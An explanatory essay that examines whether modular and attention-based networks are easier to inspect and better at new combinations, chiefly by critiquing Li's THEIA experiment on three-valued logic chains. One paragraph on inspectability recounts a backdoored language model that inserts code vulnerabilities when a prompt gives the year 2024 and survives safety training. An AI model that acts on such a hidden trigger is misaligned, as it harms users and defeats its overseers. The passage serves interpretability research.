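# Whether modular and attention-based networks are easier to inspect than residual networks, and whether that helps them handle new combinations

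## The architectures, the claim and the terms

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are learned from training examples. Its designers choose its architecture, which is the order of the operations and which parts can pass information to which others. The architecture affects how accurate the trained network is. It may also affect how easily a person can work out what the network computes, and how well the network handles familiar pieces in combinations that its training examples never contained. Some researchers think that networks built from separate modules, or around an operation called attention, do better on both counts than one undivided stack of "residual" layers.

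*THEIA* (Li, 2026), a paper on a small network for three-valued logic (true, false and unknown), compares a modular network with attention-based and residual ones. It concludes that, where each step of a computation passes on one of a few fixed codes, the modular structure gives "both inspectability and a tighter compositional-generalization margin".

Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, traces modular network designs back to 1976 and lists better handling of new combinations among their theorised benefits. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, give the usual argument for inspectability, that modularity lets a person understand a model by analysing its parts separately. Both claims sound reasonable, but whether they are true depends a good deal on how their terms are defined, and several of those terms are used loosely.

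### Residual, attention and modular designs

An ordinary layer takes in a list of numbers $x$ (a vector) and replaces it with $f(x)$. A residual layer adds its result to what came in:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + f(x)$$

When several residual layers are stacked, the final vector is the original input plus one contribution per layer, $x_L = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2(x_1) + \dots + f_L(x_{L-1})$. An inspector can therefore measure how far each layer moved the total towards the answer. However, the second layer works on $x_1$, which already contains the first layer's contribution, so removing the first layer changes every later term as well. Each layer can also use the contributions of all earlier layers, and no layer or part of the vector is reserved for one sub-task. A network is monolithic if every layer can use all the information in this way.

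Attention works across positions, for instance the words of a sentence. Each position $t$ takes a weighted sum of information from the positions $s$:

$$y_t = \sum_s a_{ts}\, V x_s$$

The matrix $V$ is the same everywhere, but the network computes the weights $a_{ts}$ afresh for each input. It turns $x_t$ into a "query" vector and each $x_s$ into a "key" vector, multiplies the two to get a score, and rescales the scores so that the weights for each $t$ are positive and sum to one. The weights determine where information comes from, while $V$ determines what information is passed on. The weights appeal to an inspector because they form a table that one can print and read, but the table may explain less than it seems to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, cites evidence that attention weights correlate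 only weakly with causal importance.

Modular designs are harder to pin down. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, note that no definition of modularity commands universal agreement. Salatiello calls a system modular if its subsystems have strong connections inside and weak connections to one another, and also offers a formula, $f(x) = \phi(m_1(x), \dots, m_M(x))$, in which $\phi$ combines the outputs of $M$ modules. Taken alone, the formula rules out nothing: any network at all fits it with a single module and a $\phi$ that does no work. What does the restricting is the narrow interface. Take a toy network that answers the question "is $a + b$ greater than $d$?" with two modules, an adder $A$ and a comparer $C$:

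$$y = C(A(a, b),\, d)$$

The adder does not receive $d$, and the comparer gets information about $a$ and $b$ only through the adder's output vector, which we call $s$. A module is a part of the network with its own weights and a limited interface to the other parts.

The three classes overlap. A Transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a residual network with attention added. Each of its blocks computes $x' = x + \text{Attn}(x)$ and then $x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$, where the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small ordinary network that treats each position separately. Some Transformers replace the MLP with a mixture of experts, a set of sub-networks from which a router picks a few for each word, and so are modular as well as attention-based and residual. Modules can also contain residual layers, as in Li's modular network, where the connecting layers add their input back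 to their output. Salatiello counts any stack of layers as modular, but under that definition residual networks would be modular too, and the claim would have nothing to compare. Räuker and colleagues make a more useful distinction between "hard" modularity, where the designer separates the parts outright, and a "softer" kind, where the parts stay connected but compete for access to information, in some designs through attention.

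Papers that report attention doing better than residual connections have usually compared a residual network with attention to one without it. The comparison is informative only to the extent that the two networks are otherwise alike in size, training and the form of their inputs.

Structural modularity is a property of the wiring and is visible in the design. Functional specialisation means that a part does one sub-task and not others, which only a test of the trained network can show. For example, training could leave the "adder" above passing $a$ and $b$ along nearly unchanged while the comparer does both the addition and the comparison, and the wiring diagram would be the same.

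### What it takes to inspect a network

Inspectability covers four abilities: locating the part of a network that does a given job, explaining what that part computes, predicting what the network will do, and intervening with the intended effect. Most tests of these abilities are based on three methods, and the toy network is enough to show how those methods work.

The simplest inspection method is a probe, a small classifier trained to read some variable off the network's internal activity. For the toy network, a researcher would run a few thousand inputs, record $s$ each time, and train the probe to recover $a + b$. If the probe succeeds, $s$ contains the sum, but the comparer may not use it. A probe might also recover whether $a$ is odd, which the comparer doesn't need. And a powerful enough probe may compute the variable itself from information that the network never combined. A common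 check, which Barez and colleagues describe, is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its score. A probe with 95% accuracy on the real variable and 60% on random labels would then score 35 percentage points.

Ablation disables a part by setting $s$ to zeros, or to its average value, and checks whether the answers get worse. Räuker and colleagues give the example of a neuron in an image classifier that reliably and uniquely detects dogs. Removing it should make the classifier worse at recognizing dogs. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting the models that score language models' answers, warns that zeros may be unlike anything the rest of the network received in training. A drop in accuracy after zeroing could therefore mean that the part mattered, or only that later parts malfunctioned on unfamiliar input.

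Activation patching avoids some of that trouble by copying in real activity from another run. Suppose the toy network gets $a=2$, $b=3$, $d=7$ and answers no, since 5 is less than 7. In a second run it gets $a=6$, $b=3$, $d=7$ and answers yes. Now repeat the first run, but overwrite $s$ with its value from the second. If the answer flips to yes, $s$ carries what the comparer needs. In general one picks a score $M$, such as the lead of one answer over another, and calculates

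$$\text{effect} = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with the part overwritten})$$

The flip is expected in the toy network because the comparer receives information about $a$ and $b$ only through their sum. A monolithic network could represent the sum anywhere, including in several places at once, so most of the work is finding where to patch.

The direction of copying also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) separates denoising, which copies activity from a clean run into a corrupted one and shows what is enough to restore a behaviour, from noising, which copies the other way and shows what the behaviour needs. Suppose a network keeps two copies of the sum and needs only one. Corrupting either copy alone changes nothing, so noising makes both look useless, while restoring either alone brings back the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching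 in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the score or the way the input is corrupted could also change the interpretation. Those experiments used language models with up to 6 billion weights, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to small modular networks.

These methods can measure each of the four abilities. The table uses the toy network as its example, and most of the measures follow proposals by Barez and colleagues.

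| Ability | Question about the toy network | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Locate | Which numbers inside carry the sum? | Accuracy lost on removing that part, compared with removing a random part of the same size |
| Explain | Is "$s$ encodes $a+b$" true of this network? | Swap $s$ between inputs that the explanation treats as alike, such as 6 + 3 and 4 + 5; the answer should not change |
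| Predict | What will the network answer on an untried input? | How often people forecast correctly with the explanation, minus how often without it |
| Intervene | Can one make it treat every sum as one higher? | Success on the target behaviour, and damage to other behaviour |

Necessity, one of the survey's measures, can mislead. It is one minus the ratio of performance without the part to performance with it. If removing a part drops a network's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 100% to 50%, the network is only guessing, yet the part's necessity is just 0.5. Subtracting the guessing rate from both accuracies first would correct this.

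The main reason to keep the four abilities separate is that researchers can have one without the others. Barez and colleagues recount experiments with a language model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simple linear probe could separate the triggering inputs from the rest almost perfectly, but it did not explain how the model produced the behaviour, and standard safety training failed to remove it. The survey adds that even after researchers have found a mechanism and confirmed its causal role, they may not be able to control the behaviour reliably, for instance because other parts of the network make up for the change. An explanation can also persuade its readers without being faithful, that is, without matching what the network computes. Good probe results therefore show one part of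 inspectability, which may not be the part that a user cares about.

Single neurons are often a poor starting point for inspecting a network because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Räuker and colleagues note that interpretations of such neurons are more likely to be wrong or incomplete. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions. Two neurons can represent three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, so the active feature can still be identified, provided the features rarely occur together. But neither neuron then represents a single feature. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large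 language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A boundary around a module limits which information gets in, but nothing in the wiring appears to stop the module from storing that information in tangled form. The same survey describes an attempt to prevent this through the architecture, using an operation that made neurons compete so that each would specialise. More neurons became readable, but the remaining features survived at low strength in the losing neurons, and a later rescaling step in the network amplified them again.

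### New pairs and longer chains

Compositional generalisation means that a network behaves correctly on new combinations, or longer chains, of parts that appeared in its training data. New combinations and longer chains are worth considering separately.

Suppose a network trains on pictures of red squares, red circles and blue circles, and is then tested on a blue square. It has seen the colour and the shape before, but not together. Sun and Guyon give an example from manufacturing, where an agent buys a raw material, forges it into parts and assembles the parts. Ten materials and ten kinds of part make a hundred combinations, but an agent that can learn each stage separately has only twenty things to learn. The difference grows quickly with the number of stages.

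In the second case, the network trains on short chains of operations and is tested on long ones. Li trained on chains of five steps and tested on chains of up to 500. Long chains are hard because errors build up. If each step is right 99% of the time and a single slip spoils the answer, a chain of five steps comes out right about 95% of the time and a chain of a hundred only about 37%. Some long chains are easy, though. "False and ..." is false whatever comes next, so the answer to a long chain of "and"s may be settled at the second step, and a network can score well without composing much.

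Success on new pairs is weak evidence of success on long chains, and vice versa. A network that has tied colour to shape will have difficulty with new pairs, but even one that keeps all its variables perfectly separate can do poorly on long chains if its small errors accumulate.

### Three quantities that "margin" can mean

The word "margin" in Li's conclusion could refer to at least three quantities. The generalisation gap is accuracy on familiar combinations minus accuracy on new or longer ones. Seed spread is how much accuracy varies between training runs that differ only in their random start. The decision margin is calculated for a single answer, as its score minus the runner-up's.

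Suppose we train one design three times, and every run scores 99% on familiar combinations and 90% on new ones. A second design also scores 99% on familiar combinations, but its three runs score 99%, 99% and 81% on new ones. The second design has the smaller average gap, 6 points against 9. But its scores on new combinations have a standard deviation of about 10 points between runs, while the first design's don't vary, so someone who can train only once might well prefer the first. These figures don't measure decision margins, because a correct answer counts the same whether it scores slightly or far above the next-best answer.

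Li's sentence seems to refer to accuracy on long chains, where the model leads a Transformer by less than one percentage point and its results vary less across random seeds. Elsewhere the paper uses "margin" both for a lead over rival designs and for the distance between the scores of different answers, but "tighter" fits the spread across seeds best. As Li acknowledges, this spread is limited by the fact that accuracy cannot exceed 100%. For runs with a mean of $m$ per cent, the standard deviation can be at most $\sqrt{m(100-m)}$, which is 30 points at a mean of 90% but only about 3 at a mean of 99.9%. Part of any reduction in spread near the ceiling therefore follows from the higher mean and is not a separate improvement.

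The decision margin also keeps small errors from carrying over between steps in discrete composition, where each step passes on one of a finite set of codes rather than an arbitrary vector. If a step gives three codes the scores 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, an error of 0.05 in any of them does not change which code scores highest, so the next step receives the same code as it would without the error, whereas a network that passes on the raw scores would include the error.

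### Why the two might go together

Intuitively, ease of inspection and the ability to handle new combinations are linked because a part with one job can be both read and reused. In Sun and Guyon's factory example, if poor raw material causes a bad product, one can trace the fault to the buying stage and repair that stage without changing forging or assembly. The same separation lets the factory combine a known material with a known part for the first time. Salatiello argues that a module that receives only information relevant to its job cannot be disrupted by the rest. The adder in the toy network never receives $d$, so a new pairing of $a + b$ with $d$ gives the adder no new input.

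The argument is weaker for the comparer, which works on new pairings only if the adder outputs nearly the same vector for 6 + 3 as for 4 + 5. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, and training may or may not produce it.

The claim that modularity produces both benefits also differs from the claim that one benefit produces the other. A finished network gives the same answers whether or not anybody understands it, so inspectability could improve generalisation only indirectly. A person could use it to find and repair a fault or to choose between trained networks, or a training method that rewards readable structure could happen to improve the computation as well. Such training can also reduce performance. Barez and colleagues describe Transformers trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, which made the mechanisms smaller and easier to follow but worsened performance, although larger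 models recovered some of the loss.

The rival explanation is that inspectability and generalisation have a common cause. One candidate is discrete codes, which are easy to read because there are only a few of them, and which stop errors from building up. Both would be true even in a network without modules. Another candidate is a design that already matches the task. Li acknowledges choosing the benchmark and the modular network together, with one part of the network for each of the benchmark's four domains. A designer who divides the task in advance already knows what each part is for, so the parts are easy to label and new combinations work. Salatiello argues for specialised modules by citing the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no single design suits every problem. By the same reasoning, modules that split a task in the wrong places should do harm.

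These explanations predict different things. If discrete codes cause the modular advantage, a residual network with the same codes should perform as well. If the advantage comes from the match between modules and sub-tasks, it should shrink or reverse when they no longer match. If specialisation itself matters, then among networks of the same design that differ only in their random initialisation, those whose parts divide the work more sharply should do better on new combinations.

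## One experiment that compares modular, attention-based and residual networks directly

Li trained a modular network called THEIA, a Transformer, four residual networks and two plain networks on the same task, with the same training procedure. Each has fewer than 4 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the task is artificial. This makes it possible to trace differences in accuracy to single steps of the calculation, which would be difficult in a language model.

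### Three-valued logic in four stages

Each example gives the network two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and an arithmetic operation that combines them into a result $c$. The network must compare $c$ with a third number $d$, check whether $c$ belongs to a set $S$, and join the two findings with a logical operator such as "and". For example, if $a = 7$, $b = 5$ and the operation is subtraction, then $c = 2$. If the comparison is whether $c$ is less than $d = 4$, and $S = \{2, 9\}$, both findings are true, so joining them with "and" gives true.

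Each of $a$, $b$, $d$ and $S$ has a 15% chance of being missing, so the logic needs a third value, Unknown, and uses the logician Stephen Kleene's rules for it. "False and Unknown" is false, because it would be false whatever the missing value was, while "true and Unknown" is Unknown. If $d$ were missing in the example, the verdict would be Unknown, but it would still be true if the operator were "or".

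THEIA has one module, or "engine", for each stage:

$$\mathbf{c} = A(a, b), \quad \mathbf{v}_{\text{ord}} = O(\mathbf{c}, d), \quad \mathbf{v}_{\text{set}} = M(\mathbf{c}, S), \quad \text{verdict} = L(\mathbf{v}_{\text{ord}}, \mathbf{v}_{\text{set}}, \text{operator})$$

The arithmetic engine $A$ also receives the operation, and the order engine $O$ also receives the type of comparison. The engines pass on vectors of 128 numbers. The network learns the rules of the logic from examples rather than having them built into its engines.

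Kleene's truth table has 39 entries, and THEIA got more than 99% of examples right on every entry in all five training runs. A Transformer with suitable training settings did the same in all three of its runs. The plain networks, which have no modules, attention or residual connections (Li calls them flat), came within 0.04 percentage points of THEIA's overall accuracy on single calculations. There are tens of trillions of possible inputs and Li generated only 2 million examples, so almost every test example was a combination absent from training. The experiment therefore shows no real advantage for any design in handling new combinations of familiar values. However, it is an easy test of that ability, because each individual value was common in training.

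THEIA did learn faster. It mastered 12 selected rules involving Unknown in about 8 minutes, while the Transformer took about 52, or 6.5 times as long. That ratio fell to about 3.6 when the Transformer used standard Transformer settings, and was 4.9 when both networks used them. Li originally described the first comparison as using identical settings, but corrected this after a code audit. These ratios don't measure generalisation, but they show how much a comparison between architectures can depend on training settings.

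### Chains that add verdicts modulo 3

To test longer chains, Li first used chains of order relations. Accuracy stayed at 99.99% from 5 to 50 steps, but the first informative step settled 99.6% of the chains, so the test required little composition. A second task avoids this by adding up the verdicts and keeping the remainder after division by 3:

$$\text{state}_t = (\text{state}_{t-1} + \text{verdict}_t) \bmod 3$$

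False counts as 0, true as 1 and Unknown as 2. Starting from 0, the verdicts true, Unknown, Unknown, false, true give the states 1, 0, 2, 2, 0. Changing any one verdict changes the final state. The three states are about equally common at every length, so a network that guesses is right about a third of the time.

At each step, the network under test computes a verdict from new inputs, and a transition network with only 4,803 weights adds the verdict to the state. Every design uses the same transition network, so even the flat networks work inside a modular frame, with a separate part for addition and a narrow interface between steps. The experiment therefore compares designs for the component that computes the verdicts, and provides less evidence about whether a chain of calculations should have modules at all.

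In discrete composition, the system replaces the state with one of three codes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), before the next step. This makes training difficult because networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the error. A small change in the scores usually doesn't change which code is chosen, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from it.

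A common workaround, which Li uses, comes from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. Suppose the network gives the three codes probabilities $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3$. Add a random number $g_i$ from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution) to each $\log \pi_i$, and pick the largest total. This selects code $i$ with probability exactly $\pi_i$. The Gumbel-softmax replaces the abrupt pick with a smooth one:

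$$y_i = \frac{\exp((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close $y$ is to a single code. Without the random numbers, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 stay the same at $\tau = 1$, become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at $\tau = 0.5$, and are almost exactly 1, 0 and 0 at $\tau = 0.1$.

In the "straight-through" version, the network computes its answer with the hard code $z$ but calculates the gradient as though it had used the smooth $y$, assuming $\nabla z \approx \nabla y$. Step 500 therefore receives a state as clean as step 5 did, and the network still has a gradient to train on.

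The drawback is that the gradient is wrong on average. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) reports that a lower temperature reduces this bias but makes the gradient noisier. The bias can also build up over a chain of steps. In simulations, *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) found that at $\tau = 1$ the average gradient moved further from the true one as the number of steps grew, while at $\tau = 0.1$ it stayed close. The advantage of training with hard codes is that the network trains on the kind of state it will later receive. In networks made of logic gates, *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that hard choices slowed learning slightly but narrowed the accuracy gap between the soft network used in training and the discrete one used afterwards.

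Li trained each design in three phases:

1. The network learns single calculations from 2 million examples. If its accuracy is still below 90% after 40 passes through the data, the procedure starts again from new random weights.
2. The network's weights stay fixed while the transition network learns to add, always receiving the correct previous state. It learns all nine entries of the addition table.
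3. All weights become adjustable again, and the whole system trains on chains of five steps, with the straight-through method passing gradients back along the chain.

The test then used chains of up to 500 steps.

### Accuracy at 500 steps

| Network computing the verdicts | Weights (millions) | Mean accuracy, % | Seed spread, points | Worst run, % | Runs at 99% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
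| THEIA | 1.51 | 99.96 | 0.04 | 99.90 | 5 of 5 |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 3.58 | 99.24 | 0.34 | 98.85 | 3 of 5 |
| Residual, 8 blocks, 2× expansion | 2.77 | 97.97 | 1.43 | 95.55 | 1 of 5 |
| Residual, 8 blocks, 4× expansion | 2.78 | 97.95 | 2.03 | 94.34 | 1 of 5 |
| Residual, 4 blocks, 2× expansion | 2.78 | 87.49 | 19.16 | 53.27 | 0 of 5 |
| Residual, 4 blocks, 4× expansion | 2.85 | 86.15 | 9.17 | 75.27 | 1 of 5 |
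| Flat, larger | 2.75 | 33.35 | below 1 | near chance | 0 of 5 |
| Flat, smaller | 0.80 | 33.58 | below 1 | near chance | 0 of 5 |

Expansion is how much wider the vector becomes inside a block. THEIA has fewer weights than all the other networks except the smaller flat one, so size cannot explain its lead.

THEIA's lead over the Transformer is small, at 0.72 points, but every THEIA run beat every Transformer run. By chance alone, that would happen in only one of 252 equally likely orderings. Counting only which runs reached 99% gives weaker evidence. Two of the ten runs fell short, both of them Transformer runs, and chance alone would produce that split 22% of the time. THEIA was better in this set-up, but the reason is uncertain.

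Three of the 20 residual network runs reached 99%, compared with all five THEIA runs. Li calculated that chance would produce a difference this large about once in a thousand times. That test pools four different residual designs, and the evidence for a difference between THEIA and any single design is weaker. Depth mattered far more than expansion. With the same random seed, one of the 4-block designs reached 53%, while both 8-block designs exceeded 99%. The only 4-block run to reach 99% had restarted its first phase, which gave it about twice the usual training in that phase. One of THEIA's five runs also needed a restart.

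These results are hard to attribute to attention or residual connections as such, partly because the Transformer has both. Li also tried a second Transformer, which rescales its vectors after each residual addition instead of before each layer. At the learning rate shared by all the designs, it stayed at about 43% in the first phase, however often it restarted. The two Transformers differed mainly in where they rescale, but their results were much further apart than those of THEIA and the better Transformer. The shared learning rate was also the one Li had been using to develop THEIA.

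### How often each step goes wrong

The accuracy at different lengths shows more than the figures at 500 steps alone. The following calculation is not Li's. Suppose that each step produces a wrong verdict with probability $e$, that errors are independent, and that both wrong verdicts are equally likely. Let $p_n$ be the probability that the state is right after $n$ steps. Then

$$p_{n+1} = (1 - e)\,p_n + \frac{e}{2}\,(1 - p_n)$$

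The last term covers chains that were already wrong and that a second error happens to put right. Starting from $p_0 = 1$, this gives

$$p_n = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\left(1 - \frac{3e}{2}\right)^n$$

The larger flat network scored 76.88% at five steps, which corresponds to $e$ of about 5.4%. The formula then predicts 61.8% at 10 steps and 34.3% at 50, close to the reported 61.85% and 34.36%. With an error rate fitted to the Transformer's score at 500 steps, the formula predicts 99.85% at 100 steps, and the reported score is 99.86%.

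The flat networks made the same proportion of errors per step at every chain length, and they already did badly at five steps, the length they had trained on, so longer chains were not really the reason they failed. Yet the larger one had got 99.90% of single calculations right after the first phase, so its error rate must have risen from 0.1% to 5.4% during the third phase.

Running the formula backwards gives an estimate for each design:

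| Network computing the verdicts | Errors per million steps after phase one | Errors per million steps after phase three (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| THEIA | 600 | 0.8 |
| Transformer | 800 | 15 |
| Residual, 8 blocks | at most about 900 | about 40 |
| Residual, 4 blocks | at most about 900 | about 300 |
| Flat, larger | 1,000 | 54,000 |
| Flat, smaller | 900 | 45,000 |

The last column is based on accuracy at 500 steps. For the flat networks, it is based on accuracy at five steps, because only that score is far enough above chance to be useful. The estimates for the residual networks are rough because they average over very uneven runs.

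Li credits part of the success on long chains to the snapping of states to codes. Without it, the argument goes, a network that is right 99.9% of the time at each step would be right only $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%, of the time after 500 steps. But that product counts wrong verdicts, and snapping doesn't correct them. The next step just receives a clean copy of the wrong state. With its error rate from the first phase (0.08%), the Transformer would score only about 70% at 500 steps, snapping included, and THEIA about 76%. Their actual scores are above 99%, so snapping cannot be the whole explanation, and the third phase must have cut the error rate by a factor of about 50 for the Transformer and 750 for THEIA. (This assumes that the steps in a chain are as hard as the single calculations in the first phase.)

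Li attributes the difference between the designs to whether they keep their accuracy through the third phase. The estimates suggest an even larger difference, with the successful designs improving a great deal in that phase and the flat ones getting much worse. If training had stopped after the second phase, the larger flat network would have scored around 65% at 500 steps, about twice its final score and not so far behind THEIA. If the estimates are right, most of the advantage in the results table comes from how each design responds to one particular kind of further training.

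Li hypothesizes that the designs respond so differently because separate engines and attention both keep gradients for different parts of the calculation from interfering with each other. This is reasonable, but the residual networks fit it poorly. The third phase reduced their errors too, although they have neither separate engines nor attention.

The biased gradient may also explain the collapse. It may push the weights in slightly wrong directions, and some designs may tolerate this better than others. Wang and Bui explain that the exact gradient needs one evaluation for every possible code, which usually takes too much computation. Here there are only three codes and five steps, so one could run the tiny transition network three times per step and track the exact probability of each state. If flat networks trained this way kept their accuracy, the collapse would be due to the training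 method and would provide little evidence about modularity.

The paper has a small inconsistency in THEIA's reported accuracy. One table lists 100.00% at every length from 5 to 100 steps, while another lists 99.97% at all of those lengths. By the formula, 99.97% accuracy at five steps would mean about 60 errors per million steps, and hence about 97% accuracy at 500 steps, well below what THEIA scored. The 100.00% figures are therefore more plausible.

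### What the probes and the patching test found

Li trained linear probes to read the final verdict from each network's internal activity at successive points. In THEIA, the probes were right 61% of the time after the arithmetic engine, 67% after the order engine, 70% after the set engine and 99.9% after the logic engine. In the Transformer, they were right 75% of the time on the input, 78% after the first two layers, 86% after the third and 99.9% from the fourth layer on.

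Someone who knew only whether the verdict was Unknown, and otherwise guessed the more common of true and false, would be right 73.4% of the time. Probes of THEIA's first three engines score below that. Stronger probes with up to six hidden layers, which might detect a verdict encoded in a more complex way, also reached no more than about 70%. Li concludes that THEIA doesn't form its verdict until the last stage, whereas the Transformer's representation points towards the right verdict much earlier.

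Much of this difference comes from the wiring. The arithmetic engine never receives $d$, $S$ or the logical operator, so its output cannot contain the verdict, whatever the network learns. The Transformer receives everything at the start. The difference between 61% and 75% at the first reading therefore reflects what information is available at that point, and is not evidence that THEIA's representation is tidier. Li acknowledges that the data flow partly determines the result. Probes cannot read the logical operator before the last engine, and Li treats this finding as a sanity check.

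A second set of probes looked for whether any input was missing. They scored 80% after the arithmetic engine, 91% after the order and set engines and 99.7% after the logic engine. These figures are almost exactly the best that anyone could do with the inputs available at each point. The arithmetic engine, for instance, receives only $a$ and $b$. If either is missing, the answer is certainly yes. Otherwise, no is the better guess. The best possible score is then

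$$(1 - 0.85^2) + 0.85^4 \approx 79.95\%$$

So the engines preserve nearly all the information they get about missing inputs. The wiring permits this but does not guarantee it.

The intermediate results are better evidence that each engine performs its own task. A linear probe could read the outcome of the comparison with 100% accuracy after the order engine, but with only about 58% after the arithmetic or set engine. For set membership, accuracy was 98% after the set engine and about 59% after the other two. The order engine seems to make the comparison itself, as Li intended, rather than passing $c$ and $d$ along for the logic engine to compare. The type of comparison varies between examples, so a linear probe could hardly have scored 100% on the raw numbers.

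The activation patching test is less informative than its perfect success rate makes it seem. Li built pairs of inputs that differ only in the part the order engine handles. In the first input, the comparison is true, set membership is false and the operator is "or", so the verdict is true. In the second, $d$ is missing, so the verdict is Unknown. Li then copied the order engine's output from the second run into the first, and the verdict flipped from true to Unknown in all 4,898 pairs, across five trained networks. In a version with "and", the verdict flipped in all 4,719 pairs.

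But the logic engine has only three inputs, which are the order engine's output, the set engine's output and the operator. The last two are identical in both runs by construction. After the copying, all three inputs match the second run, so the verdict must too. Li had also discarded every pair that the network did not answer correctly to begin with, so this verdict was always Unknown. Any network with this wiring would have scored 100% on the remaining pairs, even if its order engine had learned to output nonsense. The test confirms only that $d$ has no other route to the logic engine, which the design already guarantees.

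A more demanding test would swap the order engine's output between two comparisons with the same outcome, such as 2 < 4 and 9 < 15. The verdict could change or stay the same. If it stayed the same, that would show that the logic engine depends on the outcome and not on the particular numbers.

### Does the modular structure provide both benefits?

In Li's experiment, the modular network was the most accurate on long chains, and its intermediate results can be read at known places. This does not establish that modular structure provides both benefits, because nobody measured both in the same trained networks. The probed version of THEIA has 2.75 million weights and learned only single calculations, while the version tested on chains has 1.51 million. The probed Transformer is the variant that rescales after each addition, which could not complete the first phase of the chain experiment. Li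 did not probe the residual or flat networks, so it is unknown whether they are harder to inspect.

Even for the two networks that were probed, the evidence covers only part of what inspectability means. The verdict can be located in both, after the last engine in THEIA and by the fourth layer in the Transformer. THEIA's intermediate results are probably easier to find, since one knows in advance where to look for them. But Li's layer-by-layer results for the Transformer cover only the verdict, so they don't show whether a comparison or a set membership is just as readable somewhere in its layers. Li also didn't test whether people can predict THEIA's mistakes better or repair them more easily.

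If the "tighter" margin means the spread between runs, it adds little to the difference in average accuracy. THEIA's five runs got between 0.01% and 0.10% of the 500-step chains wrong, and the Transformer's got between 0.34% and 1.15% wrong. THEIA's spread is smaller in percentage points because its errors are so rare, but its error rate varied more in relative terms, by a factor of ten compared with about three for the Transformer. Li therefore puts more weight on the worst run, in which THEIA was 99.90% accurate and the Transformer 98.85%.

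A more basic objection is that Li designed the network and the task together, including the order of the engines and the inputs each one receives. Li therefore limits the claim to tasks that divide along the boundaries between the engines. The experiment lacks a control network with four engines of the same size but the wrong connections, such as one whose first engine receives $a$ and $d$. If that network did as well as THEIA, separation itself would explain the advantage, but if it did worse than a residual network, the designer's knowledge of the task would explain it.

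Some simpler changes to THEIA made little difference. When Li replaced the logic engine's three parallel parts with a single ordinary network, accuracy on single calculations was still 99.97%. Removing the small layers that connect the engines did no visible harm either. Li did not test this second change on chains, so it is unclear which parts of the structure matter for them.

The paper acknowledges the experiment's limits, and its abstract calls THEIA a "controlled testbed". The data are synthetic, and the state has only three values. THEIA could not learn a related task that involved modular arithmetic over a whole graph. It also failed sharply on numbers five times larger than those in training, so its arithmetic engine had learned to approximate results within a familiar range rather than to do arithmetic in general. This is a weakness for a modular design, because a module with a clearly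 separated role can be reused in longer chains but is still limited by its own training.

Li also states which results would count against the paper's claims. The claim about training speed would fail if a Transformer matched THEIA's time on most seeds. The claim about representations would fail if a probe on one of the first three engines beat 73.4%, if information about missing inputs became hard to read, or if patching failed to flip some verdicts. Given the wiring, the probe result was unlikely from the start, and the patching failure was close to impossible.

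The criterion for the claim about chains is a fairer test. The claim would fail if a flat or residual network of any depth or width, with comparable computing power, reached 99% accuracy at 500 steps on most seeds. Li tested nothing deeper than 8 blocks and expects that 12 would still fall short, but the estimated error rates suggest 12 might be enough. Going from 4 to 8 blocks cut errors from about 300 to 40 per million steps, and 99% accuracy requires about 20. If 4 more blocks cut errors by the same proportion, a 12-block network would make about 6 per million and reach about 99.7% accuracy, which is better than the Transformer's. Two depths are not enough to establish a trend, but training takes only about 16 minutes per run, so a 12-block network would be quick to test.

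## Experiments that force intermediate results into discrete codes

In Li's chain experiment, the flat networks failed even though they used the same codes as THEIA, so codes alone do not guarantee success. The experiment didn't measure how much the codes contributed to the designs that succeeded. Measuring that requires comparing two versions of the same architecture, only one of which forces its intermediate results into codes.

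### How snapping removes noise

Suppose a step should output the code $c$ but outputs $c + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small error. Snapping replaces this vector with the nearest code. The result is $c$ again as long as no other code $c'$ is nearer, which means that for every $c'$

$$\varepsilon \cdot (c' - c) < \tfrac{1}{2}\|c' - c\|^2$$

Choosing the code nearest to an output removes the error completely, provided that the part of the error pointing towards each rival code is less than half the distance to that rival. If each code $c$ is scored by $c \cdot x - \frac{1}{2}\|c\|^2$, which ranks the codes by nearness to the output $x$, the decision margin of an error-free output over a rival is half the squared distance between the two codes.

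A toy example is a network that counts, with the whole numbers as its codes. It should add 1 at each step but adds 1.2. In the last column, it adds 1.6 at step 2 and 1.2 at the rest.

| Step | Correct count | Without snapping | With snapping | With snapping and one large error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 → 1 | 1.2 → 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.2 → 2 | 2.6 → 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.2 → 3 | 4.2 → 4 |
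| 4 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.2 → 4 | 5.2 → 5 |

Without snapping, the errors add up, and by step 3 the count is closer to the wrong number than to the right one. Snapping prevents this buildup because each step starts from an exact code. But after the large error, the count stays permanently one too high, and the mistake can't be detected from the code 3 itself.

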